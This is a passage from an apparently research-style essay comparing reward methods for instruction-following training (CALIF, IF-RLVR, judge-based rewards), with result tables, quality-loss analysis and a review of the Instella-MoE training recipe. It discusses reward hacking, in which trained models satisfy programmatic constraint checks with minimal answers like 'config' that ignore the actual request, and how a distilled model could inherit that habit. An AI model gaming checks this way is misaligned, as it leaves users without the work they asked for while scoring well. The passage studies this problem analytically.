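| Tülu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.3% | 4.95 |
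| Qwen3 4B with reasoning, own judge | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning, larger judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

CALIF led on compliance for both models, and the larger judge led on quality. The quality ratings are somewhat biased toward the judge bonus, because the judges in training used the same rating prompt as the final evaluation. Using a judge also requires running another model or generating a rating for every answer.

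When a program can check whether an answer is correct, the reward doesn't need a judge or a likelihood. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) trains models on mathematics problems with added constraints. Its main measure on MathIF counts an answer only if it is correct and meets every constraint. Checking correctness by program works for the flower-shop problem, which has a single right answer, but not for a request to explain a piece of code.

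### Whether the loss was avoidable

Averaged over the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59 compared with 4.51. Yoon and colleagues also found that, on prompts where the starting model failed the checks and the trained model passed, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 with IF-RLVR.

The two figures cover different prompts, so they don't show that about 1.8 points of IF-RLVR's loss were unnecessary. Constraint satisfaction rose by 7.7 points with CALIF (a net gain of about 23 prompts out of 300) and by 18.0 points with IF-RLVR (about 54 prompts). The additional prompts that IF-RLVR passed probably include more of the hardest constraints, such as the ban on repeating any word, which limit how good a compliant answer can be. Part of the 2.05-point loss may therefore be an unavoidable result of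 obeying those constraints.

On prompts that the starting model had already passed, IF-RLVR lowered quality by 1.26 points, while CALIF changed it by only 0.01. These prompts are better evidence because the starting model's own answers show that it could already write better answers that met the constraints, so this part of the loss was avoidable.

Answers that still failed the checks after IF-RLVR also seem to have become worse. The 44.93% of answers that passed can account for only about 0.7 to 0.9 points of the overall fall of 1.55. The rest implies a loss of roughly 1.1 to 1.5 points among the answers that failed. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from five configurations, but a loss of that size on failed prompts brought no improvement in the IFBench score.

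These results don't show which method gives users more answers that are both compliant and good. IF-RLVR passes about 1.3 times as many prompts as CALIF, so CALIF produces more such answers only if its passing answers are good more than about 1.3 times as often as IF-RLVR's. The quality ratings make that plausible, but Yoon and colleagues report average ratings, not how many of the passing answers were good. Comparing the two methods on prompts that both newly passed would show more clearly how much of the 2.05 points was avoidable.

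### What a laboratory's report describes

At least one developer still uses a reward that doesn't measure whether an answer fulfils the request. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a training stage of 1,400 steps on IF-RLVR prompts. Programs check the constraints, and the reward is proportional to the share of constraints an answer meets. An answer gets no reward unless it also contains a properly formatted block of reasoning. According to the report, OLMo 3 used the same partial-credit recipe.

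The Instella-MoE developers chose programs over a learned reward model and write that this "avoids reward hacking on long reasoning traces". A policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model, and a word counter is much harder to exploit. But answers like "config" earn the reward without exploiting any error, because they do satisfy the constraint.

This stage produces a specialist in instruction following. A later stage trains the final model to match the probabilities that its teacher models assign. If the specialist has learned to neglect requests, the final model could pick up the habit even though the later stage uses no verifier. The developers evaluate instruction following with IFEval and IFBench, whose scores would not show this habit.
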